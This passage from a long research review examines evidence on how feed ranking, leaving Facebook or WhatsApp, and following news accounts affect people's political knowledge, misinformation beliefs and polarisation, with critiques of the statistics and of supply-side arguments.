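| Bridging-based | Those with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Those with the most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own |

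Three of the claims were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The others were forecasts. July 2023 did turn out to be the hottest July on record. The S&P 500 share index was not lower at the end of July than at the end of January, and President Biden's approval rating was not above 44%.

If the truth is *T* (100 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and a person's belief is *B*, that person's error is (*T* − *B*)². The group's collective error uses its average belief instead. Suppose two people give the July forecast ratings of 50 and 70. Their individual errors are 2,500 and 900, an average of 1,700, while the collective error is (100 − 60)², or 1,600. After reading a feed, they become more polarised, moving to 30 and 90. Their average belief is still 60, so the collective error hasn't changed, but the average individual error has risen to 2,500 because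 one of them is now much further from the truth.

To compare the rules, Burton and colleagues drew 10,000 random groups of 100 people from each condition and calculated how often a group under one rule did better than a group under another, with 50% meaning no difference. Groups with intelligence-based ranking had lower collective error than groups with personalised engagement ranking 60% of the time, and lower individual error 72% of the time. Bridging-based ranking produced more agreement than personalised engagement ranking 65% of the time, but it produced less agreement than each of the other three rules.

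The researchers conclude that personalised engagement ranking, which most resembles what platforms do now, led to less accurate and more polarised beliefs than any other rule. Ranking by total votes, without personalisation, did much better, beating the intelligence-based rule 83% of the time on collective error and 75% on individual error. If these results are right, the problem comes from showing people what their own side likes, which engagement ranking can avoid.

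But the percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Each condition had only about 200 people, so any two groups of 100 drawn from it shared about half their members and gave similar results. A small difference between two conditions due to chance could therefore produce a percentage far from 50. If the ranking rules made no difference at all, the figure for one topic would be about equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%. The average over three unrelated topics would fall between about 18% and 82% in 95 out of 100 such experiments. Only the 83% result above is outside that range, and only just, so the experiment doesn't establish that any of these rules makes people more accurate than another.

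Two of the three forecasts also turned out to be false, so a rule that made people more doubtful of everything, like Carla, would have looked accurate on two of the three topics.

The findings on how people felt about the feeds are firmer, because the researchers used standard statistical tests. People shown the personalised engagement feed found its posts more insightful than people in any other condition found theirs. That gives platforms a reason to keep such ranking whether or not it misleads anyone. The team deliberately tested highly simplified algorithms as a first step, Lorenz-Spreen says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*.

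### Audits of what ranking shows

An audit measures what an algorithm shows people but not what they come to believe. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), 243 X users installed a browser extension in late 2023. The extension recorded their normal use for a week, then limited their home page to one feed for a week and to the other for the next, in random order.

Links to news sites made up 3.26% of posts in the chronological week and 0.94% in the ranked week. The sites in the ranked week were less extreme and less in line with the user's politics. They were also slightly more reliable, according to the paper's abstract, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, so "higher quality" in the title refers to political balance.

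Only a few months earlier, Gauthier and colleagues found more activists and more conservative content in X's ranked feed. Both results can be true because Wang and colleagues rated only posts that linked to news sites. If an algorithm replaces ten links to partisan sites with two links to moderate ones and eight posts by activists who link to nothing, an audit of news links will record fewer and more moderate sources. It will miss the increase in activism, which a researcher would find by classifying every post. Both teams found that X's ranking sharply reduced the amount of news.

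Wang and colleagues also found that people who had seen more reliable news sites in a given week rated the news they saw as slightly *less* credible. This is only a correlation, but it is another reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how accurate their news is.

Facebook reduced news even more, and the change is easier to date because Meta announced it. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organisations. Average reactions per post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, after Meta began showing people less news and political content. The outlets kept posting at about the same rate, and reactions to pages such as Walmart's and the NFL's went up.

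Reactions are only a proxy for how many people saw the posts. Traffic to a subset of the outlets' own sites stayed fairly stable, which suggests that people had not lost interest in news. Reactions also recovered from about 630 per post to about 1,190 when Meta ended the policy in January 2025.

Low-quality outlets lost the most. They had drawn more reactions per post than other outlets around the 2016 and 2020 elections, and this advantage disappeared while Meta was suppressing news. Only low- and medium-quality outlets recovered in early 2025. But Talaga and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new ranking or the political news was responsible, because their data end on 13 February 2025, only five weeks after the announcement and early in Donald Trump's second term.

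### Do people prefer worse news without an algorithm?

Low-quality news may do well in ranked feeds because people like it and the algorithm just responds to their preferences. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2025) found that lower-quality news drew more engagement on all seven platforms they studied. One was Mastodon, which doesn't rank posts by predicted engagement, so ranking can't be the only cause.

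Ranking could still make the difference larger. Suppose 3% of the people who see a low-quality story like it, compared with 2% for a high-quality one. In a chronological feed that shows each story to 1,000 people, the low-quality story would get 30 likes and the high-quality one 20, or 1.5 times as many. An algorithm that divides the same 2,000 views in proportion to those rates would show the low-quality story to 1,200 people and the high-quality one to 800. The low-quality story would then get 36 likes and the high-quality one 16, or 2.25 times as many.

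A company can also use ranking to reduce that lead, for example by penalising sources with a record of falsehoods. Facebook's ranked feed had less untrustworthy material than its chronological feed in 2020, even though low-quality outlets on Facebook drew more reactions per post that year. The effect of ranking on falsehoods depends on whether the penalties, which the company controls, outweigh the lead in reactions.

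### Why the results differ

An estimate from Facebook's feed is weak evidence about X's, and vice versa, because the experiments were three years apart and the platforms had different owners and ranking rules. In 2020 Meta was deliberately ranking election falsehoods lower, while X's algorithm in 2023, months after Elon Musk bought the company, favoured activists over news outlets. An estimate may not even hold for the same platform later, since reactions to news on Facebook fell by more than three-quarters within a few years of the Meta experiments.

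It also matters whether an experiment switches ranking on or off. Guess and colleagues only switched it off, for people who had mostly used ranked feeds for years. Gauthier and colleagues did the same for most of their participants and also found no effect on opinions. They found an effect only among people who switched ranking on. They suggest that followed accounts may also help explain why some experiments that paid people to leave Facebook found political effects. It would be hard to find many Facebook users who had never used a ranked feed, so researchers may not be able to repeat there the part of the X experiment that found an effect.

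The outcomes also differed, though both teams measured dislike of the opposing party and neither detected a change. The opinions that shifted on X concerned events in the news that summer, and people are probably more open to persuasion about a new criminal case than about which party they support.

Knowledge and accuracy bear more directly on whether people can know what is true, and there is little evidence that ranking harms either. On Facebook, replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones had no detectable effect on political knowledge, while removing reshares lowered knowledge of the news. None of the experiments on real platforms switched on a ranked feed and then tested whether people could tell true claims from false ones.

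## Is it the platform, or what people do on it?

The ranking experiments changed a platform's software but not which accounts people followed. Two people with the same app and the same ranking can still see very different things if one follows newspapers and the other follows footballers. What television viewers see varies just as much, depending on which programmes they choose.

Imagine four people who take a ten-question quiz on current affairs. Farah and Greg both get their news on Instagram, where Farah follows several news outlets and Greg follows none. Helen watches a careful public broadcaster, and Ivan watches a partisan cable channel.

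| Quiz score out of 10 | Gets careful reporting | Gets little of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | Farah: 6 | Greg: 4 |
| Television | Helen: 7 | Ivan: 5 |

Here, using Instagram lowers a person's score by one point, and missing out on careful reporting lowers it by two. Farah scores lower than Helen but higher than Ivan.

Suppose a pollster compares "social media" with "mainstream" and doesn't ask what people follow or watch. If 70% of the Instagram users are like Farah and only 20% of the television viewers are like Helen, both groups average 5.4. The pollster finds no difference, even though Instagram lowers every user's score by a point. If 30% of the Instagram users are like Farah and 70% of the viewers are like Helen, the averages are 4.6 and 6.4, a gap of 1.8 points, which is nearly twice the effect of Instagram. So the same four scores could produce a null result like Lee's or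 a gap like the ones in the European surveys, depending only on who is in each group.

Some traditional news audiences resemble social media audiences. IT-Online reports figures from an American survey during the 2020 campaign, in which 8% of people who relied on social media were following news about the candidates very closely, compared with 11% of those who relied on local television and 37% of those who relied on cable television. The local television group also came closest to the social media group in how little they knew. *Study links regular use of Fox News, Twitter, and Facebook* (Dolan, 2020) describes research that associated all three with knowing less about Covid-19, which puts a broadcaster in the same group as two social media platforms. These are correlations, so they don't show that any of these sources made people less informed.

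What people see within one platform matters too. *Political knowledge and misinformation in the era of social media* (2020) surveyed British voters repeatedly during the 2015 election campaign and tracked the political information that reached them on Twitter. People learned politically relevant facts from news media posts and the parties' positions from party posts. A survey question about how often people use Twitter would not have separated these effects.

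### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Deactivation experiments test the effect of using a platform by paying some users to stay off it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran by far the largest, in partnership with Meta (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of each group $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the others $25 to stay off it for one week. The experiment therefore compares people who were back on the platform for the last five weeks with people who mostly stayed off it.

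Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of political knowledge (-0.033 standard deviations, interval -0.069 to 0.003). The estimate for Instagram was closer to zero (interval -0.028 to 0.050). But the index combined three kinds of question, and for Facebook the estimates for two of them had opposite signs.

One kind of question tested whether people could tell recent news events from plausible events that hadn't happened. People who left Facebook scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on these questions, about a fifth of the gap between college graduates and everyone else. They were less likely to know, for example, that undercover agents had foiled a militia's plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court.

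Another kind tested whether people could tell true statements from misinformation circulating at the time. People who left Facebook did slightly *better* on these, by 0.042 standard deviations. They were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, that Hunter Biden's laptop proved Joe Biden took bribes, or that Biden was a paedophile. Their belief in the true statements didn't change, so they hadn't become more doubtful of everything, the way Carla had.

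The improvement is much less certain than the loss. On its own it would count as significant (p = 0.012, interval 0.009 to 0.075). But Allcott and colleagues tested dozens of outcomes, and some will look significant by chance. They therefore calculated a q-value, which was 0.132. This means that if they accepted this result and every stronger one, they should expect about 13% of the accepted results to be false alarms, above the 5% limit they had set in advance. In *Did access to Facebook help Trump in the 2020 election*, Gentzkow told PsyPost that it was surprising to detect any effect on belief in misinformation, since most people see so little of it.

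People who left Facebook mostly didn't replace it with news. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who kept Facebook used the app for about 43 minutes a day. Those who left spent about 8 more minutes a day on apps such as YouTube and Snapchat, 2 more on Instagram and only 1 more on news apps. People who left also reported getting political information slightly less often from television and online news. Allcott and colleagues suggest that they may have been getting those outlets' stories through Facebook.

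So the experiment mostly compared using Facebook with using little in its place. It is good evidence that people got some news from Facebook that they wouldn't otherwise have heard, but not that Facebook informs people as well as a newspaper would.

The participants were also a small and unusual group. Meta sent 10.6 million invitations to recruit the 19,857 Facebook users. Before the researchers weighted the results, the sample was more liberal and more interested in civic matters than most users. People who wouldn't leave Facebook for $150 may depend on it more than the participants did, or have friends who post quite different things.

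### The same experiment in other countries

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test in France during the 2022 presidential election. The study paid about half of 2,246 Facebook users, chosen at random, €80 to leave Facebook for several weeks. At the end, participants read twelve headlines, half of them true, and said which were true.

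People who left knew less about political news, mainly because they recognised fewer true headlines. Their knowledge of sport and entertainment didn't change, and neither did their belief in false headlines. The researchers calculated that the data on false headlines were about 17 times as likely if leaving had no effect as if it had one. This is evidence against the improvement Allcott and colleagues saw, although French voters in 2022 may have seen fewer popular falsehoods than Americans did in 2020.

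Arceneaux and colleagues report a loss of political knowledge of 0.07 standard deviations with a p-value of 0.003, but these two figures are hard to reconcile. With 547 people told only to leave Facebook and 1,129 in the comparison group, the difference would have to be about 0.15 standard deviations to produce a p-value that low. The 0.07 may be a regression coefficient on a different scale, in which case the effect was about twice as large as it looks. Many participants also admitted to checking Facebook during the experiment, so the effect of leaving completely would be larger still.

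Two earlier experiments had similar results. Americans who gave up Facebook for a month before the 2018 midterm elections ended up less informed, and so did people in Bosnia and Herzegovina who gave it up for a week in 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Combining the studies, Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that leaving Facebook lowers political knowledge by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

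The researchers think this is because Facebook informs people who don't go looking for news. For example, someone who never opens a newspaper may learn news about the election from a friend's post. This explanation fits the results, but it is an interpretation. The researchers found no robust differences when they checked whether older or more educated users lost more.

WhatsApp provides another comparison because its chats have no ranking algorithm. For *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2025), Tiago Ventura, Joshua Tucker and two colleagues paid Brazilians to stop opening photos, videos and audio on WhatsApp in the three weeks before the 2022 presidential election. The participants saw fewer false rumours, but they were no better at telling four true headlines from four false ones.

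That study was small, so the team ran a larger one in India, South Africa and Brazil before elections in 2024. *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) reports that 2,220 people completed it. Some avoided photos, videos and audio for four weeks. Others limited their time on WhatsApp to five minutes a day, according to the slides, or ten, according to the abstract of *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*. Participants saw less misinformation, but they also kept up less well with political news, and they became neither better nor worse at judging which headlines were true.

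Removing reshares from Facebook feeds had similarly reduced both the false stories and the news that people saw. The same happened on WhatsApp, which doesn't rank messages, so people who receive less from their friends seem to miss some rumours and some real events whether or not an algorithm ranks what they see.

A planned study, *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe*, may provide a broader test. It would have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut down on social media for two weeks, with news knowledge as one of four main outcomes. Until results are available, most of the evidence comes from the few weeks before elections, when friends have more political news to pass on than usual.

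### Following different accounts

Deactivating Facebook changes both the platform people use and what they consume, because they also lose every page they followed there. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) kept people on the same platform and changed only what they followed.

In March 2024, researchers asked 3,395 users of Instagram or WhatsApp in France and Germany to follow two accounts for two weeks and turn on notifications. A randomly chosen group followed news accounts. In this group, the Germans followed two national newspapers, Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and Süddeutsche Zeitung. The French followed the public broadcaster France Info and Hugo Décrypte, a popular news influencer whose coverage resembles that of mainstream outlets. The other participants followed accounts about subjects such as cooking,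 films or art.

The researchers surveyed everyone before and after the two weeks. The second survey included questions about events from those two weeks, which nobody could have answered at the start. The table shows how much more the news group improved than the other group.

| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of current affairs | +0.07 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
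| Having heard of true stories | +0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Having heard of false stories | +0.03 | -0.03 to 0.10 |
| Truth discernment | +0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Trust in the news | +0.13 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Feeling informed | +0.01 | -0.04 to 0.05 |

The effects were small. Knowledge rose by 0.12 of a correct answer, or about one extra correct answer for every eight people. But two accounts are a tiny addition to a feed that may draw on hundreds, and participants didn't have to read anything.

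Discernment improved because people believed more of the true stories, not fewer of the false ones. But the test of false beliefs was weak. The researchers couldn't find any new false stories circulating in France and Germany during the two weeks, so they used older ones, which news coverage from that fortnight was unlikely to correct. People also learned something without feeling better informed, though researchers often worry that news on social media makes people feel informed without learning anything.

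Leaving Facebook for five weeks lowered Americans' news knowledge by 0.098 standard deviations. In France and Germany, following two news accounts for two weeks raised news knowledge by 0.07 standard deviations. The two effects shouldn't be ranked because the countries and quizzes were different, but they were roughly the same size, even though following two accounts is a smaller change than leaving a platform.

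Altay and colleagues made some people like the invented Greg more like the invented Farah, and showed that they then knew a little more. They didn't compare people like Farah with people like Helen, so the result doesn't show that a well-chosen feed is as good as a broadcaster. The researchers also chose the outlets that participants followed, picking reliable, popular and non-partisan ones. People choosing for themselves would often choose differently, and some countries have few such outlets.

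The notifications are a bigger complication. The researchers found no significant effects among participants who followed the accounts but didn't show that they had turned notifications on. That group had only 746 people, half as many as the group that did everything asked, so it could have been too small to show an effect. People who turn notifications on may also be more motivated in general. But if the notifications caused most of the effect, the experiment is mainly about alerts from news organisations. Those alerts appear on the phone's screen whatever the feed's algorithm does, and newspapers' own apps send them too.

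*Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, by Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Americans used X for 28 days during the 2024 campaign through an app the researchers had built. The app hid political leaders' posts from some participants, who became less susceptible to misinformation. Low-credibility content made up only 0.4% of the political news in ordinary feeds, so much of the benefit may have come from not seeing the politicians' own posts. Many of the test claims were the kind politicians repeat, such as the claim that Arizona counted 10,000 illegal votes in 2020.

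This evidence is less reliable than the evidence from France and Germany. About half of the participants dropped out. The scoring of the written claims also rewarded certainty, because participants got credit for calling a false claim "definitely false" but not for calling it "probably false".

Political messages don't always mislead people. Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, randomly invited voters in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu to join WhatsApp groups run by political parties. Joining increased their political knowledge and made them better at telling true news from false, while also pushing them towards the party that ran the group. The Brazilian experiment, also on WhatsApp, found no change in accuracy, but it removed photos, videos and audio of every kind rather than adding political messages. Because the two experiments tested different changes, they don't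 give a single answer to whether WhatsApp misinforms people.

### Waiting for news to turn up

Many people don't follow any news accounts and assume they will hear about whatever matters. Researchers call this assumption the "news finds me" perception. *Believing “news will find me” is linked to sharing fake news* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Ian Hawkins and Scott Campbell surveyed 337 Americans three times between August 2022 and March 2023. Participants rated statements such as "I rely on my friends to tell me what's important when news happens" and said whether they had shared stories that turned out to be false or exaggerated.

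People who agreed more strongly with these statements in the second survey reported sharing more false stories in the third, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier answers. Use of Facebook and Instagram was associated with stronger agreement, and use of Reddit with weaker agreement. People who used their phones specifically to get political information also agreed less, while those who used them mainly to keep in touch with others agreed more.

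All of the participants were white, leaned Republican and described themselves as holding strong "Alt-Right" beliefs, so the findings may not apply to other people. The measure of sharing is also weak, because people can report having shared a false story only if they later learned it was false, and those who never check what they share will learn this least often. If people who wait for news to reach them check less, Hawkins and Campbell will have underestimated the link between waiting for news and sharing false stories.

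The deactivation experiments suggest that these people are partly right, since Facebook users heard about events they would otherwise have missed. *How social media users get their news* (2026) suggests how this happens. The researchers followed a group of Australian social media users over time, including people who said they avoided the news. They repeatedly saw these people come across information about major events in memes, opinionated posts, comment threads and posts calling someone out. The researchers ask whether people who say they avoid the news are avoiding news or only the news media.

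A pollster who asked these Australians how often they got news on social media might well hear "never" and count them as uninformed, or as people who don't use social media for news. Some would then do better on a quiz than their answers suggest, which would make the comparison between channels less reliable.

But people can hear that something has happened without knowing much about it. A joke about a minister's resignation usually makes sense only to people who know about the resignation, so a reader can infer that the minister resigned. The joke probably won't mention the reason or the source, and it would look the same if the resignation were only a rumour. Close observation of a small group can show that people learn of events this way, but not how common it is or how often they get the facts wrong. Quizzing people on events that appeared in their feeds would help answer those questions.

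### Who chooses what people follow?

Platforms matter as well as people's habits, because they help form those habits. Someone who wants to be better informed can follow a newspaper on Instagram as easily as buy one, but platforms also influence whom people follow. X's ranked feed, for example, led people to follow more conservative accounts.

Suppose that 1,000 people join a platform that recommends news outlets to new users, and another 1,000 join one that recommends celebrities. A year later, 400 people on the first platform follow news outlets and 100 on the second do. On both platforms, those who follow outlets score 6 on a quiz and the rest score 4, so the averages are 4.8 and 4.2. If the recommendations caused the difference in what people follow, the platform caused the whole 0.6-point gap. A researcher who adjusts for what people follow will still find no difference between the platforms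 and may conclude that only habits matter.

The numbers could also have come about because people who were already interested in news preferred the first platform. In that case, the platforms caused nothing, and the researcher's conclusion is correct. A survey of who follows what can't distinguish between these two explanations, however large it is.

The same habit can also have different results on different platforms. Altay and colleagues note that if their participants had followed news accounts on TikTok, they might never have seen a post from those accounts, because most people there watch the "For you" feed, which gives little weight to followed accounts. A person who follows two outlets that each post ten times a day would get all 20 posts in a chronological feed. If a ranked feed let through one in ten, they would get 2 a day, and if it let through one in a hundred, they would get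 one every five days.

Platforms can change how much news people see without their users doing anything. After the drop in reactions to news that Talaga and colleagues found on Facebook, someone who had followed the same five newspapers since 2021 was probably seeing much less of them. When Altay and colleagues wrote their paper, Instagram recommended news only to users who opted in, so Greg was unlikely to happen upon a news outlet to follow. Some of their participants said they hadn't realised they could follow news organisations on these apps.

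How people use a platform can also change what its algorithm recommends. Altay and colleagues describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which videos from news channels played in the background on people's YouTube accounts. YouTube then recommended more news, and people watched more of it. But experiments that encouraged people to see more news have mostly found little or no effect on what they knew.

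Some preferences do seem to follow people from platform to platform. Dolan (2025), in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news*, reports that lower-quality news drew more engagement in Mosleh and colleagues' study of seven platforms. The study compared posts by the same person, so a large following can't explain the difference. Asking people to change isn't very effective. The French researchers sent messages to some of the people who had left Facebook, on topics such as checking information and looking for varied sources. These people knew more about politics midway through the experiment, but the advantage had gone by the end. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports that nudging people who followed sources of misinformation didn't change whom they followed.

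In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to separate the platform's influence from that of its users with a model of Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model determined which posts by politicians and news outlets each user saw, and the other determined which of those the user retweeted. In simulations, a chronological feed spread users' retweets across more accounts and made the audiences of different accounts overlap more. Simulated warnings about manipulation and prompts to think about accuracy had neither effect.

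The researchers conclude that, for these interventions, changing what people see affects the structure of the debate more than changing how they respond. This result depends heavily on the model's inputs. The researchers gave the warnings and prompts the small effects measured in earlier experiments, so these could hardly have done much. They also had data on retweets but not on views. A user who retweeted a newspaper twice in a month might have seen 20 of its posts and passed on one in ten, or seen 200 and passed on one in a hundred. The researchers had to use the model to infer which, and therefore how much was due to the platform and how much to the user. Retweets also don't show whether anyone believed something false.

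"It's the habits, not the platform" is reasonable advice for Instagram users who want to know more, since following a couple of good outlets with notifications on seems to help a little. But that doesn't mean the choice of platform makes no difference, because platforms affect which habits people form and how well those habits work. A better test would randomly assign people new to social media to different platforms, let them follow whomever they liked, and quiz them a year or two later. Paying established users to leave for five weeks can't test this, because they come back to the accounts they already follow.

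## Could social media do harm that comparisons between individuals miss?

The experiments described so far changed what some people saw but not the supply of information. When a few thousand people leave Facebook for six weeks, newspapers don't change their headlines and politicians don't change what they post. If social media has made that supply worse, it is worse for both the people who left and the people who stayed.

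Suppose half of a country reads the news in a ranked feed and the other half reads stories from the same publishers on the publishers' own sites. Before the feed existed, 4% of stories had a serious error. Publishers then find that the feed rewards whoever posts first, so they all cut back on checking, and the rate rises to 7%. Researchers pay some feed users, chosen at random, to switch to the publishers' sites. Serious errors appear in 7% of the stories read by both those who switch and those who stay. The experiment therefore shows no difference, although ranking has raised the error rate for everyone by three percentage points.

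Statisticians call this problem interference, which means that one person's treatment affects other people's outcomes. Let *s* be the share of people who use the feed, and let *E*(1, *s*) and *E*(0, *s*) be the error rates that users and non-users face. An experiment on individuals estimates *E*(1, *s*) − *E*(0, *s*). The feed's effect on the average person is

*s* × [*E*(1, *s*) − *E*(0, *s*)] + [*E*(0, *s*) − *E*(0, 0)]

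The first part is the users' disadvantage, multiplied by their share of the population. The second is the change for people who never open the feed. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is three points. The second part could also be negative. If users who catch mistakes make newspapers more careful, as Posner hoped bloggers would, everyone benefits, and the experiment doesn't measure that benefit either.

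If social media made it equally harder for everyone to know what is true, including people who don't use it, that would be a real harm, but feed users would be no worse off than newspaper readers. A government might then have good reason to regulate how feeds rank posts, even though a feed user would have no reason to switch to a newspaper.

People can also suffer from what others believe. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes how false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp in India in 2018 and were implicated in mob killings of 29 innocent people. Comparing what WhatsApp users and non-users know about current affairs would not measure that harm.

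### What ranking rewards and teaches

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have concentrated on whether a ranked feed changes its users and have neglected how ranking affects the messages available to everyone. Ranking rewards some messages, and people who post learn which ones spread, which over time changes the supply for everyone. Clementson thinks this is how mixed findings about short-term persuasion, including the null results from Facebook and the shift in opinion on X, can coexist with serious risks to the information system as a whole.

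Ranking could increase the share of careless posts even if no account became less careful. Suppose careless accounts write 10% of the posts on a platform. Ranking brings them more followers, so their output grows by 4% a month, while that of careful accounts grows by 1%. Careless accounts would write 11% of posts after three months and 24% after three years. A three-month experiment would miss most of that increase.

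Careful accounts would speed this up by learning to copy the careless ones. Simulations of Facebook suggest that people learn such behavior quickly. Participants rewarded for sharing interesting posts, accurate or not, came to share more interesting falsehoods, while those rewarded for accuracy shared more accurate posts, even dull ones. In a related experiment, people who had learned to expect rewards for sharing misinformation kept sharing more of it than others did after the rewards stopped, which suggests they had formed a habit.

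These results come from ordinary users choosing which posts to share, so they may not apply to a newspaper with editors and a libel lawyer. They also concern rewards rather than ranking, and chronological feeds have likes too. Lower-quality news drew more engagement even on Mastodon, which doesn't rank posts by engagement. Ranking adds a second reward because popular posts reach more people.

In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model how these two rewards reinforce each other. What users like and share changes the ranking, which changes what they see and can like next. In the earlier example of a low-quality story with a slightly higher like rate, one round of ranking raised its lead in likes from 1.5 times to 2.25 times. If the software divided the next 2,000 views in proportion to those likes, the lead would grow to about 3.4 times. In the model, giving more weight to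 likes and shares increases engagement, but also misinformation and polarisation, so a company that profits from engagement has a reason to do it anyway. The model shows that this loop is possible, but doesn't measure how strong it is on any real platform.

The political scientist Kevin Munger, commenting on the Meta experiments, suggests that social media's largest effect by far is the effect of audience feedback on producers. This claim comes from Munger's own model of supply and demand, and it would be hard to check against the Meta experiments because none of them changed the feedback that producers as a whole received.

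### How posts reach people who don't use the platform

People who don't use social media would be worse off only if newspapers and broadcasters picked up some of these changes. In *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation*, Bruns describes one way this happens. Journalists watch social media for new statements from well-known politicians and include them in the day's coverage, where a much larger audience sees them. Bruns cites several studies in which tabloids helped bring fringe and conspiracist ideas into the mainstream. More reputable outlets also spread propaganda when they report it without context, sometimes because they misunderstand objectivity or fear losing access.

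The economist Julia Cagé and the computer scientists Nicolas Hervé and Béatrice Mazoyer found causal evidence of this kind of influence in France. They collected most of the tweets written in French between August 2018 and July 2019 and matched them to stories from about 200 news outlets. An important event will be popular on Twitter and get a lot of coverage even if one doesn't cause the other. So they looked for differences in popularity that depended on how busy Twitter was at the time and how well connected the first people to tweet about the event were. Stories that became more popular on Twitter for these reasons got more coverage in the mainstream media.

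That result concerns how much coverage a story got, not whether it was accurate. Editors who follow Twitter might cover a true story they would have missed. They might also spend a day covering a quarrel that matters only to Twitter users, and then readers who have never had an account would hear less about subjects such as the city budget.

A false claim that appears both on social media and in the news did not necessarily start on social media. Bruns stresses that false claims can come from anywhere and that older media amplify them too. If a president makes a false claim in a speech, reporters will probably cover it whether or not the president also posts it. To blame social media for the coverage, a researcher would have to show that the claim would have received less coverage without social media.

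### The case against blaming social media

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that public debate exaggerates how much false material people see, how far algorithms are to blame, and how strong the evidence of wider social harm is. One of their main points is that large audience figures should be compared with the total amount people see. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. In early 2023, the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States had 776 million views combined, or 0.04% of all views. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

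Budak and colleagues also argue that algorithms on average push people towards more moderate content and offer extreme content mostly to those who have looked for it. Effects on attitudes fade quickly, so they are unlikely to build up in someone who sees a false story now and then. This is a strong case against the idea that feeds show ordinary users a lot of false information.

It is less effective against Clementson's argument. Most of the exposure figures count material from sources that researchers have classed as untrustworthy. If every respectable newspaper's error rate rose from 4% to 7%, those counts wouldn't change, because the newspapers would still be classed as trustworthy.

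Budak and colleagues even cite a finding that gives Clementson some support. Among links that people had publicly shared on Facebook at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data. A publisher who uses shares to judge what readers want is therefore learning from an unusual minority, and may give everyone what that minority likes. But publishers can also see how many people visit their own sites, which should correct some of the distortion.

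In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, Williams relies more on historical evidence, which answers the supply argument better. If social media had made the information supply worse for everyone, whole populations should have become more misinformed. But a 1964 study estimated that about 70% of American voters couldn't say which party controlled Congress, and Joe Uscinski and colleagues found no systematic evidence in four separate analyses that conspiracy thinking had increased over time.

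Trends cover both users and non-users, so unlike the experiments, they can reveal a decline that affects both groups. But they don't show what would have happened without social media. If better education lowered belief in a conspiracy theory from 30% of adults to 25%, but worse information from social media raised it by five points, surveys would show 30% throughout.

Williams also points out that political polarisation in the United States increased most between 1996 and 2016 among older people, who used social media least. This too is a comparison between individuals, so it could miss indirect exposure. If television producers were taking stories from Twitter, older viewers would see those stories without having an account.

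Comparing countries avoids part of this problem, because most countries have their own newspapers and broadcasters. Levi Boxell and colleagues measured dislike of opposing parties in twelve rich countries over four decades. It rose most in the United States, where the rise began long before social media, and it fell in half of the countries, including while social media was spreading. So either social media doesn't increase this dislike everywhere, or other things can outweigh its effect. However, people in a country could come to dislike their opponents less while their beliefs became less accurate.

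Williams is fairly confident that social media isn't the main cause of America's problems with truth and trust. The realignment of the parties by education and the growth of partisan broadcasting both seem more important. Williams accepts that social media may still have made these problems somewhat worse.

In a later essay, *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, Williams (2025) suggests that social media mainly reveals views that were already popular but that editors used to keep out. This is also a supply effect. If a third of a country already believed something false that newspapers never printed, the feed could fill with it without anyone changing their mind. People who hadn't believed it would then see it more often, and repetition makes falsehoods seem less inaccurate.

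### Symptoms, small effects and slow ones

Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reject the claims that misinformation is rare and that it has no causal effect on important outcomes. They say it is common enough to matter under "reasonably inclusive definitions". Much of this disagreement is about what counts as misinformation. The Chicago Tribune's misleading vaccine story would count under a broad definition but not under one based on a list of untrustworthy sites, and its audience was so large that including it would raise the total considerably.

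The argument about causes is harder to settle by counting. *Misinformation is a symptom*, a reply to Ecker and colleagues, accepts that misinformation shapes the form false beliefs take, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism, but denies that it therefore causes people to refuse vaccines. On this view, distrust or polarisation makes the misinformation appealing. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* answers that a symptom can have effects of its own. Distrust may make people more open to false claims, and those claims may then deepen the distrust. The test is whether anything would be different in an otherwise identical world without misinformation.

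A parent who distrusts doctors might refuse a vaccine whether or not they read online that it causes autism. If they read that claim and believe it, the misinformation has given them a false belief without changing what they do. That is enough to count as harm when the question is whether people can know what is true.

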